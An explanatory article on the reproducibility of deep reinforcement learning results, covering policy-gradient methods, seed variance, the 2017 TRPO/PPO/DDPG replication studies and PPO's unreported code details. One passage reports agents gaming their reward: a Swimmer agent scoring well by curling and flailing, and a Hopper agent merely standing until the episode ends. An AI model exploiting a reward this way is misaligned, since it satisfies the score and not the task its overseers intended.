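# Why deep reinforcement learning results are hard to trust

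## What deep reinforcement learning is and what a reported result claims

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward measures how well the program did but doesn't identify the right action, whereas in supervised learning each example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph labelled "cat". In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training changes the network's weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine its output.

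The field grew quickly after two successes highlighted in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017). Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at DeepMind trained networks to play a range of Atari 2600 video games at a superhuman level, using only the screen pixels and a reward signal. In 2016, AlphaGo, which combined reinforcement learning with supervised learning and conventional search, defeated a world champion at Go. A large literature followed, much of it reporting new training methods and the scores they reached, so its value depends on what those scores mean.

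### The training loop on a small task

*Pendulum* is a free simulation from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement-learning software. In it, a motor at the pivot of a pendulum has to swing the free end up and hold it there. The simulation is simple enough to describe in full.

The pendulum and its physics form the *environment*. Its *state* at any moment consists of the angle and the speed of rotation, which reach the program as three numbers (two coordinates of the free end, and the angular velocity). The *action* is a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. After every action the environment returns a *reward*:

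$$r = -\left(\varphi^2 + 0.1\,\dot{\varphi}^2 + 0.001\,u^2\right)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle away from upright in radians, $\dot{\varphi}$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque. The reward penalizes leaning, moving and, very slightly, using the motor. It is 0 at best, when the pendulum is upright, still and unpowered, and about −16.27 at worst. An *episode* begins at a random angle and stops after 200 steps. The sum of its rewards is the *return*, the usual score in this field. A pendulum that hangs motionless throughout receives a reward of about −9.87 per step, for a return near −1,974. A good controller gets a return much closer to zero, but how close depends on the starting angle.

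The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, in this case a small network with three inputs and one output. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course explains that during training, the output is usually the centre of a bell curve from which the program draws the torque at random. The program draws at random because it can learn only about torques that it tries.

Training then goes round a loop:

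1. Give the network random weights.
2. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record every state, torque and reward.
3. For each torque, add up the rewards that came after it.
4. Change the weights slightly, so that torques with better-than-usual consequences become more probable.
5. Discard the recording and return to step 2 with the new policy.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, explains that old recordings are discarded because this kind of update needs data from the most recent policy. Some other algorithms store and reuse old recordings. Either way, the policy determines what the recording contains. A policy that only jiggles the pendulum at the bottom fills its recording with states near the bottom, so the next update can teach it nothing about balancing at the top. If a lucky sequence of pushes carries the pendulum higher, the update makes those pushes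 more probable, and the next batch contains more high swings to learn from.

### The objective and the update

The loop's target is the expected discounted return. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, define it as

$$\eta(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

On the left, $\eta$ is the quality of the policy, which depends on the network's weights, $\theta$. On the right, $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward at the next, and so on up to the last step, $T$; $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all episodes the policy might produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Researchers often train on the discounted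 sum but report the undiscounted one, as Duan and colleagues do.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program estimates from a batch of episodes which change of weights would raise it. REINFORCE, an algorithm of 1992 and the simplest of the *policy-gradient* methods, uses the estimate

$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\,(R_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_k$$

Here $g$ is the estimated gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises $\eta$ fastest. $M$ is the number of actions recorded in the batch across all episodes, and $k$ numbers them. $p_k$ is the probability the policy gave to action $k$ when choosing it, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_k$ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. $R_k$ is the discounted reward from that action to the end of its episode, and $b_k$ is a reference level that depends only on the state, typically an estimate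 of the discounted reward the policy usually collects from there. The program multiplies $g$ by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the weights.

Suppose that from some position the pendulum policy usually collects −900 over the rest of the episode. Once, it applies a torque of 1.5 and collects −700. The bracket is +200, so the update makes a torque near 1.5 more likely in that position. Another time, it applies −0.5 and collects −1,000. The bracket is −100, so that torque becomes less likely. In general, the update raises the probability of better-than-average actions and lowers that of worse-than-average ones (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*).

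But the +200 reflects everything that happened after the push, including dozens of later pushes. The formula must average over many episodes to distinguish a good torque from a mediocre one that was followed by good ones. Two popular refinements of the method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limit how much a single update can change the policy.

### Why one run differs from the next

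A *run* is one complete training process, from random weights to the finished network. The *random seed* is the number from which the computer generates the random choices in a run (the initial weights, the starting angles and the torques it draws). Running the same method with a new seed generally produces a different network. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that the researcher chooses and training does not change, such as the learning rate, the size of the network and the number of episodes in a batch.

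In reinforcement learning, the agent (the program that acts and learns) produces its own training data, and Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of the data depends on what the agent has already learned. Supervised learning also has seeds and hyperparameters, but its training examples stay the same however badly a run begins. Patterson and colleagues trace the differences between reinforcement learning runs to two sources, which they liken to nature and nurture: the agent's initial weights and the stream of experience it then meets. The initial weights also affect that experience. If a pendulum controller's first random weights happen to make it push in time with the swing, it reaches the top early and uses the remaining batches to learn to balance, while a controller with less lucky weights is still collecting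 data near the bottom.

A reward also gives less information than a supervised label, which provides the correct answer. An agent that receives a reward of −6 can't tell from it which torque would have earned −5. An action's effect may also appear only many steps later, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Schulman and colleagues point out that the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action mixes with the effects of the actions before and after it. In supervised learning, a falling loss, the error measure that training minimises, is usually a sign of progress, but OpenAI cautions that in policy-gradient training the corresponding quantity can fall while the policy gets much worse.

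Patterson and colleagues show how large the spread can be even on a toy problem. They used the deep Q-network (DQN), the algorithm behind the Atari results, to train 1,000 agents with the same hyperparameters on Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Most agents finished with a return near −450, and a smaller group near −250. The mean, about −425, describes hardly any of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed that identical settings can give different scores on larger tasks too.

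### Atari and MuJoCo

To compare methods, researchers need shared tasks, and in the 2010s they relied mostly on two families of them.

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers use Atari 2600 games for reinforcement learning. The network receives the screen image, chooses one of a few joystick moves, and receives reward based on the game's score. Arulkumaran and colleagues attribute the environment's popularity to its range of games, which vary in genre, appearance and difficulty. Pong is nearly trivial for these methods, but Patterson and colleagues describe Montezuma's Revenge as nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Good results across dozens of these games gave some reason to think a method wasn't just tailored to one of them.

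A robot's motor accepts any value in a range, unlike a joystick with only a handful of positions. Algorithms that compare actions one by one cope badly with this, because even ten motors with only three settings each allow 59,049 combinations. Duan and colleagues argued in 2016 that work on such continuous control lacked a common benchmark like ImageNet, the picture collection used in computer vision, and they published 31 tasks with reference code. For walking and running, they chose the three-dimensional physics simulator MuJoCo because it better models contacts, such as a foot hitting the ground.

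Four of the simulated bodies appear in many papers. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a running creature with a front and a back leg. These three move only in a vertical plane, while Humanoid has arms and legs and can fall in any direction. In the versions by Duan and colleagues, the goal is to move forward as fast as possible, with penalties for excessive motor effort and for falling over. Early in training, these penalties can lead the agent to settle for standing still or diving slowly. Many researchers used these bodies through OpenAI Gym, a software library that gave every environment the same interface.

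Simulation also made experience easy to collect. Schulman and colleagues taught simulated bipeds to run using the equivalent of one to two weeks of real-time experience. A physical robot would have fallen repeatedly while gathering that experience.

Papers can define the score on one of these tasks differently and still report it under the same name, such as "Hopper". Duan and colleagues averaged the return over every episode of training, which favours methods that learn quickly. In their comparison of network designs, Henderson and colleagues averaged the return over the last 100 episodes after two million steps, which measures performance at the end of training.

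### Three ways to reproduce a result

A second team can check a published score by running the original code on the original task, or by writing its own code from the paper's description. It can also test whether the conclusion holds in a new setting, such as a different game or robot.

Researchers use the terms for these activities inconsistently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found the same few words used in incompatible ways. They say "reproducibility" only when a different team works with the original code and data, and "replicability" when that team writes its own code. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, define "reproducibility" the same way, but they call a result "robust" if it holds with new code on the same data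 and "replicable" if it holds with the same tools on new data. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes two conventions that contradict each other. *Stability is Stable* (2023) recounts that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, changed its definitions in August 2020 to bring them closer to those of the US National Academies. Because the definitions conflict, it is safer to describe what the second team did than to rely on these terms.

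Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed dataset to share. The agent learns from an environment instead, and the random seed determines much of what it encounters there. Rerunning the code with the original seed should give the same number, apart from small numerical differences between machines, but this confirms only that the code produces the reported result. Rerunning it with new seeds tests whether that result depended on luck.

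Re-implementation tests whether the paper's description includes what made the method work. It can also expose mistakes that a re-run would repeat, which is why Pineau and colleagues see value in it even when the code is public. They report that Raff tried to re-implement 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them overall, 85% where the original authors helped, and 4% where they did not reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, so the gap does not measure the value of their advice, but it is consistent with the suspicion that papers leave out important details.

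The most demanding test of a result is whether it holds in a new setting. If a method beats its rivals on Hopper and loses to them on Walker2d, the Hopper result may be genuine, but it supports a claim only about Hopper.

### Agent claims and method claims

The claim that AlphaGo defeated a world champion is about one trained system, whereas the claim that one algorithm trains better Hopper controllers than another is about a procedure and all the networks it might produce. In Patterson and colleagues' analogy, a trained system is one laboratory rat, an algorithm with all its hyperparameters set is the rat's subspecies, and an algorithm whose hyperparameters are not yet set is the whole species.

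Testing a claim about a single trained agent requires running that agent under the conditions the claim covers, for enough episodes to average out lucky starts. The agent's training history hardly matters. If a pendulum controller can balance the pendulum from every starting angle, the claim that it can do so is true even if it was the only success in fifty training runs.

A claim about a method needs independent runs with different seeds. Running the same network for ten thousand more episodes measures that network more precisely but doesn't show how a network trained with another seed would perform. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs ended very badly in PuddleWorld, another toy problem. A researcher who makes ten runs there has roughly a 60% chance of seeing no bad one, and will then conclude that the method is better and steadier than it is. In this case it took about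 20 runs to capture the spread and 30 to estimate the average well.

A 95% confidence interval, the range meant to contain the true mean, narrows with more runs. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard formula gives a half-width of about 2.5 standard deviations with three runs and 0.7 with ten.

To claim an improvement, a researcher also needs a *baseline*, an existing method to compare with, and must tune its hyperparameters as carefully as those of the new method. Duan and colleagues, for instance, tuned most of their algorithms the same way. They tried each combination of settings with five seeds on selected tasks and kept the one with the highest mean return minus standard deviation, which penalized settings with erratic results. A comparison on one task supports a claim about that task only, so a claim about continuous control in general needs comparisons on many tasks.

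A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about a method's mean performance, so it shrinks towards zero width as runs are added. Patterson and colleagues therefore also recommend the tolerance interval, which estimates the range in which, say, 90% of individual agents will fall. With more runs, this interval settles at the method's real spread. Someone who can train only one agent will find that range more useful than the mean.

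## The 2017 replication experiments: same algorithm, different code and seeds

In 2017, researchers mostly at McGill University set out to measure how much deep reinforcement learning scores depend on factors other than the method being tested. They had noticed that papers using TRPO as a baseline on HalfCheetah reported best average returns ranging from 2,889 to 4,855, with different settings and amounts of training. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) retrained TRPO and one other algorithm on Hopper and HalfCheetah, changing one setting at a time. Henderson and colleagues, a team that included three of the same people, then extended the study to four algorithms.

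The four algorithms were TRPO, PPO, ACKTR and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG). ACKTR, like TRPO and PPO, is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. DDPG trains a second network to predict the return from an action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. In the main tests, each setting got five runs of two million steps, always with the same five seeds. The scores below are averages over the five runs. The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much such an average typically differs from the average over unlimited runs.

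### Three programs for one algorithm

A researcher who needed TRPO as a baseline in 2017 could download at least three implementations: its inventors' code, rllab (the library Duan and colleagues published with their benchmark) and OpenAI Baselines. Henderson and colleagues trained all three with the same policy network, which had two layers of 64 units each.

| Code for TRPO | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
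|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code beat OpenAI Baselines by 1,734 points, about six times the standard error of the difference, so unlucky seeds probably don't explain the gap. The 629-point gap between rllab and Baselines is only one and a half standard errors and could be luck. On Hopper, the Baselines code did as well as the original. DDPG showed a similar spread on HalfCheetah, where three implementations scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. A new method that scored 1,500 on HalfCheetah would appear to do seven times as well as TRPO or worse than it, depending on which TRPO implementation it was compared with.

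The test was not fully like for like. The rllab version could use only a linear function, not a network, to estimate the reference level that the update subtracts. In a further comparison under default settings, Henderson and colleagues gave rllab and the original code 20,000 steps of experience per update, against a default of 5,000. Some of the gap may therefore come from settings rather than the programs themselves. This weakens the claim that code alone produced the difference, though it hardly matters to someone choosing a baseline, who downloads the program with its limitations. Henderson and colleagues did not trace the gap to particular lines of code, though later work on PPO and TRPO did.

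The paper's own figures for TRPO on HalfCheetah also differ. A second table reports a mean return of 1,254.5, compared with the earlier 205, although both results used OpenAI Baselines and, according to the text, the same default settings. The table's caption doesn't give the training length, and longer training may explain the difference.

### Network size and reward scale

Papers at the time used policy networks of several sizes. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 ± 62 with two layers of 64 units, 2,592 ± 196 with three layers of 100, 50 and 25 units, and 61 ± 33 with two layers of 400 and 300 units. On HalfCheetah, PPO's score fell from 2,201 to −1,180 with the largest network.

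PPO might still work with a large policy network if its other settings were changed. Henderson and colleagues found that each update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network as with the small one. They suggest that PPO's learning rate, or its limit on the size of an update, would need adjusting to match. On Hopper, enlarging only the network that estimates returns did little harm (the score was 2,704). The larger policy network didn't hurt TRPO on Hopper either, where the original code scored 2,980 with it and 2,674 without it. So the damage came from one combination of algorithm, network and other settings. A team that chooses a network to suit its own method, then uses it for every algorithm in a comparison, may unknowingly make the baseline perform worse.

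Reward scale also affected DDPG's results, though in principle it should matter even less than network size. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers that DDPG's prediction network has to fit. Several papers reported that multiplying rewards by 0.1 in training helped. Islam and colleagues found the opposite on HalfCheetah, where unscaled rewards gave much higher returns. In the later experiments, DDPG failed to learn on HalfCheetah with factors below 0.01, and the effect of a given factor changed with the task and with layer normalization, a rescaling of the signals inside the network. Henderson and colleagues recommend retuning the factor whenever DDPG is used as a baseline.

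The two papers disagree about the best batch size for TRPO. Islam and colleagues got their best results with 25,000 steps per update, the largest batch they tried. Henderson and colleagues got their best results with 1,024, and their results worsened with each increase. Islam and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so their larger batches also gave the agent more total experience, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Copying either batch size without its training budget could easily produce a poor baseline.

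### Ten runs in two groups of five

In the best-known result of this work, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with their best settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were far apart, and a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Henderson and colleagues report the same test with identical figures, so both papers describe a single experiment rather than an experiment and its replication.

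A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups come from the same distribution. Here they did, because the same code with the same settings produced all ten runs, so the t-test rejected a true hypothesis. Henderson and colleagues conclude that seeds alone can "create statistically different distributions", which cannot be literally true because all ten runs came from one distribution.

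How to interpret the p-value of 0.0016 depends on how the ten runs were split. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five (252 ways to pick five, halved because the groups are interchangeable). With a sound test and the usual threshold of 0.05, about one such split in twenty would be significant by chance, or six of the 126 on average. For ten scores drawn from a single normal distribution, putting the five best in one group and the five worst in the other typically gives a p-value of a few thousandths, which is close to 0.0016. So if someone chose the split, the result is roughly what ten ordinary runs would give, and it is no evidence that TRPO is unusually erratic.

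Both papers describe the split as random. Islam and colleagues write that they "randomly average two groups of 5", and the later paper's supplement gives a similar account, though its main text mentions only a split. Neither paper gives the number of splits tried. Islam and colleagues also say they aimed to find out whether it is *possible* to get a significant difference this way, a question that could be answered by trying splits until one produced such a difference. If they drew only one split, their result had about a one in 600 chance of occurring.

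The published t-statistic and p-value don't match. In an ordinary t-test of five runs against five, a t of −9.09 would give a p-value below 0.001. The published values appear to be averages over many tests along the training curve, and an average of p-values can't be interpreted as a p-value. The same procedure on Hopper gave p = 0.18, which Islam and colleagues reported in a footnote and the main text of the later paper omits. Reporting how many of the 126 splits gave a significant difference would have been more informative.

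The demonstration is still a valid warning about selection. A researcher who can pick which five runs to show can make the same algorithm look like a strong method or a weak baseline. Islam and colleagues point out that several public codebases included a routine that searched for the best random seed, and Henderson and colleagues list papers that reported only the best two, three or five of their runs.

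The spread of scores is better evidence of how much seeds matter. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for DDPG on HalfCheetah ran from 3,664 to 6,574, while the interval for TRPO on Hopper ran only from 2,854 to 3,076. Seed sensitivity therefore varies a good deal with the algorithm and the task, so no single number of runs suits every comparison. *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that three seeds were too few to settle the order of its methods.

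### Rankings that changed with the task

Henderson and colleagues also ran their four algorithms on the Walker2d and Swimmer tasks. In Swimmer, a chain of jointed links has to propel itself through a fluid. The table gives mean returns, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 1,254.5 (999 to 1,464) |
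| Hopper | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |
| Walker2d | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 107 (101 to 118) | 214 (141 to 287) |

DDPG ranked first on HalfCheetah and TRPO last, but the order was fully reversed on the other three tasks. Five runs are too few to distinguish many of the neighbouring ranks, but t-tests found a significant difference between DDPG and TRPO on all four tasks (p = 0.002 on HalfCheetah and 0.033 on Hopper). A paper could therefore present DDPG as the best of the four algorithms by showing only HalfCheetah, or as the worst by leaving HalfCheetah out.

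Henderson and colleagues attribute the reversal to how stable the simulated bodies are. HalfCheetah is stable, but Hopper falls over easily, and DDPG's random exploratory actions can knock it down before DDPG has learned anything useful. TRPO's last place on HalfCheetah may also partly reflect the code, because these runs generally used OpenAI Baselines, the implementation with the lowest TRPO score on that task in the codebase test.

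A return can also mislead about what an agent has learned. On Swimmer, an agent can get a return of about 130, more than the average for PPO, ACKTR or DDPG, by curling up and flailing instead of swimming. A learning curve that levels off at 130 looks like successful training, but the researchers saw the flailing in video replays. On Hopper, DDPG learned to stay upright until the episode ended after a thousand steps, because the environment gives a small reward for every step without a fall. Henderson and colleagues therefore ask authors to show the trained policy in action alongside its score.

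### What a fixed seed leaves to chance

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) showed in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that removing the variation caused by seeds takes much more than publishing them. Neural networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Even with a fixed seed, the order of additions can differ from one run to the next, and because computers round their results, a different order can change the last digits.

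Because the agent produces its own training data, such differences can grow: a tiny change in the weights eventually tips one choice of action the other way, and from then on the agent learns from different experience. To measure the effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a version of DQN in which they controlled every source of randomness, and trained it on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps. Five runs gave exactly the same score, 146.7. They then let the sources vary one at a time, again with five runs each:

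| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 12% |
| Choice of stored experience for each update | 132.8 | 7% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 44% |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 38% |

With every seed fixed, GPU arithmetic alone spread the final scores by 12%. Five runs on one game are too few to rank the sources of variation. Nagarajan and colleagues single out only one difference in spread for the final networks, between initial weights and GPU arithmetic, and it passed a lenient 10% significance threshold. The last row also differs from the others because the game itself became harder, repeating the agent's previous move a quarter of the time.

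Even the fully controlled program produced a different learning curve on a second computer with another graphics processor, operating system and set of libraries, though each machine repeated its own curve exactly. An exact repeat therefore requires the original hardware and software as well as the code and seeds. Exact repeats help researchers find bugs or examine a suspicious result, but not judge a method. The repeatable score of 146.7 was higher than the average of every group in which something varied, so anyone who published only that run would have reported a lucky result that could be reproduced exactly.

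### What changed in practice

Henderson and colleagues recommend reporting every hyperparameter and implementation detail, for the baselines as well as the new method. They also recommend checking that a baseline reaches its originally published score before using it, making many runs with different seeds, and testing whether differences are significant. They do not say how many runs are enough; Islam and colleagues had asked for more than five. Henderson and colleagues propose judging whether a sample is large enough with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed scores to estimate their uncertainty. However, *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) warns against trusting bootstrap intervals from fewer than about 100 seeds.

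Joelle Pineau, a co-author of the paper, helped bring some of this into the rules of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. In 2019 its organizers required authors to complete a checklist on hyperparameters, the number of runs and error bars. They also said they "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that present experiments with a new algorithm. According to Pineau and colleagues, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The organizers also invited outsiders to reproduce accepted papers, and teams from 73 institutions took on 173 of them.

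On the checklist, authors marked error bars "not applicable" for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful in judging a paper. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of the work. Their figures also cover all of machine learning, not just reinforcement learning.

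Later audits make it harder to credit the checklist with the growth in open code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compares the trends before and after conferences introduced checklists, as four of the five leading AI conferences have done. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code grew by about 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it. Authors may also choose a conference by its requirements, which would make any effect harder to measure. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) examines accepted papers at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, including NeurIPS, and finds that code availability dropped markedly at all of them in 2025, even though the share of papers on experimental topics rose.

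Authors may answer "No" to the question about open code in the NeurIPS checklist, and reviewers may not reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes the checklist, answers "No". But reproduction has gained standing. NeurIPS 2026 includes an official track for it, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026).

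Those audits count code, not training runs. Some recent papers show better habits with runs, but they don't show how common those habits are. *CIG* (2026), which presents an exploration method, reports five seeds for every experiment, with bootstrap intervals around the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), which studies learning from stored data, uses seeds 0 to 3 for tuning and new ones for the final results, ten on one benchmark and five on another. Using new seeds keeps a lucky tuning run out of the final results. Henderson and colleagues used five runs in 2017, and that is evidently still an acceptable sample size.

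Researchers who all use one well-tested library at least share its quirks, which should help with the codebase problem, but there are now many such libraries. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, with matched hyperparameters and five runs per game. With Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines, half of the runs beat the human reference score. With RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did. Tianshou's developers traced their library's result to a misleading code example, so a user who followed the instructions would have got the weak version.

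The three stronger programs also differed from one another on nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 tests at the 5% level. Hundal and colleagues traced some of the differences to OpenAI Baselines, which let each episode run longer than the other two programs did. When the researchers set the same limit for all three, the Baselines average on the game Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, in line with the others, and the differences disappeared on three of the nine games.

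They then repeated three of Islam and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments using the Stable Baselines3 implementation of DDPG. A smaller network now performed as well as the largest one, which had clearly done best in 2017. Unscaled rewards no longer had an advantage over scaled ones. Only the advantage of a batch size of 128 appeared again with the new implementation.

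## PPO and TRPO: how much of the gain came from unreported code

The 2017 experiments showed that different programs for TRPO could give very different scores, but they did not identify the code responsible. OpenAI introduced PPO that same year as a simpler replacement for TRPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reported that PPO beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all the simulated robot tasks tested, and presented a new training objective as the main advance. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), by a team at MIT and the hedge fund Two Sigma, found nine further changes in the standard PPO program that the 2017 paper had barely described or left out. It concluded that these changes produced most of the gain.

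### How each algorithm limits an update

A policy-gradient estimate is reliable only for policies close to the one that collected the batch. A very large update can ruin the policy, which then collects poor data for the next update.

TRPO and PPO both track how far the policy has moved with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded action $a_k$ in state $s_k$, and the denominator is the probability of that action under the policy that collected the batch. Both algorithms also use the *advantage*, $A_k$, an estimate of how much better than usual things went after the action. It replaces $R_k - b_k$ in the REINFORCE formula.

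TRPO puts an explicit limit on the change:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathrm{E}\big[\rho_k A_k\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\big] \le \delta$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. For the pendulum, it compares the old and new bell curves of torques in the same state. The limit $\delta$ is small, between 0.04 and 0.13 in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the divergence within this limit takes a lot of computation at every update, because the program has to calculate how the divergence curves as the weights change.

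PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathrm{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$, and any below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$. Ordinary gradient steps can maximize this objective, and the program can go over the same batch several times.

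With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the pendulum push whose advantage was +200 contributes 200 to the objective at the start of the update, when the ratio is 1. If the push becomes 20% more probable, it contributes 240. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped product would be 300, but the clipped one is still 240, and PPO takes the smaller. Raising the ratio above 1.2 therefore doesn't increase the objective, so the push's gradient is zero there. For the push with an advantage of −100, the contribution rises from −100 to −80 as the ratio falls to 0.8, then stays at −80 if the ratio falls further.

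The minimum matters when an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If the bad push becomes more probable and its ratio reaches 1.5, it contributes −150, not −120, and the gradient still acts to lower its probability. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) states that clipping removes an action's gradient exactly when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$, or the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\varepsilon$.

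However, a zero gradient does not hold the ratio in place. Every update starts with all ratios at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so the learning rate, not clipping, limits the first step. Later steps that adjust the probabilities of other actions change the same weights and can push a ratio further out. When Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid, PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded $1+\varepsilon$. The average KL divergence stayed within TRPO's limit, but it rose throughout training without the nine extra changes, whereas with them it peaked halfway and then fell, so the clipped objective alone did not determine how far the policy moved.

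### Nine changes in the PPO program

Engstrom and colleagues call these changes *code-level optimizations*: alterations to the training procedure that appear only in the code, or that the paper treats as minor details. They found nine in OpenAI Baselines, the standard PPO program:

1. Value clipping limits how far the estimate of future reward can usefully move in one update.
2. Reward scaling divides each reward by a running measure of spread.
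3. Orthogonal initialization sets the starting weights by a particular scheme, with a different scale for different layers.
4. Learning-rate annealing lowers the learning rate as training proceeds.
5. Reward clipping cuts rewards off at a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
6. Observation normalization rescales the numbers that describe the state to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts those numbers off too, usually at −10 and 10.
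8. Hyperbolic tangent activations put an S-shaped function between the network's layers.
9. Global gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

Schulman and colleagues did report at least one of these, the use of hyperbolic tangents in their networks. Engstrom and colleagues studied the first four most closely.

Value clipping concerns a second network, the value network, which predicts the discounted reward still to come from a state. The PPO paper trains it to minimize the squared error $(V - V_{\text{target}})^2$. The code minimizes

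$$\max\big[(V - V_{\text{target}})^2,\; (\mathrm{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon, V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - V_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

Suppose the old prediction is 5, the target is 7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Moving the prediction to 5.2 reduces the squared error from 4 to 3.24. Moving it to 6 would reduce the ordinary squared error to 1, but the clipped prediction would stay at 5.2, and the loss uses the larger of the two errors, 3.24. Moving the prediction beyond 5.2 therefore doesn't reduce the loss in this update. The 0.2 is an absolute amount here, so how restrictive it is depends on the size of the rewards.

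Reward scaling changes the size of the rewards used in training. At each step, the program multiplies a running total by the discount factor and adds the new reward. It then divides that reward by the standard deviation of all the totals so far. With a standard deviation of 50, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1. The standard deviation shifts as the agent improves, so the same reward can count for more early in training than late.

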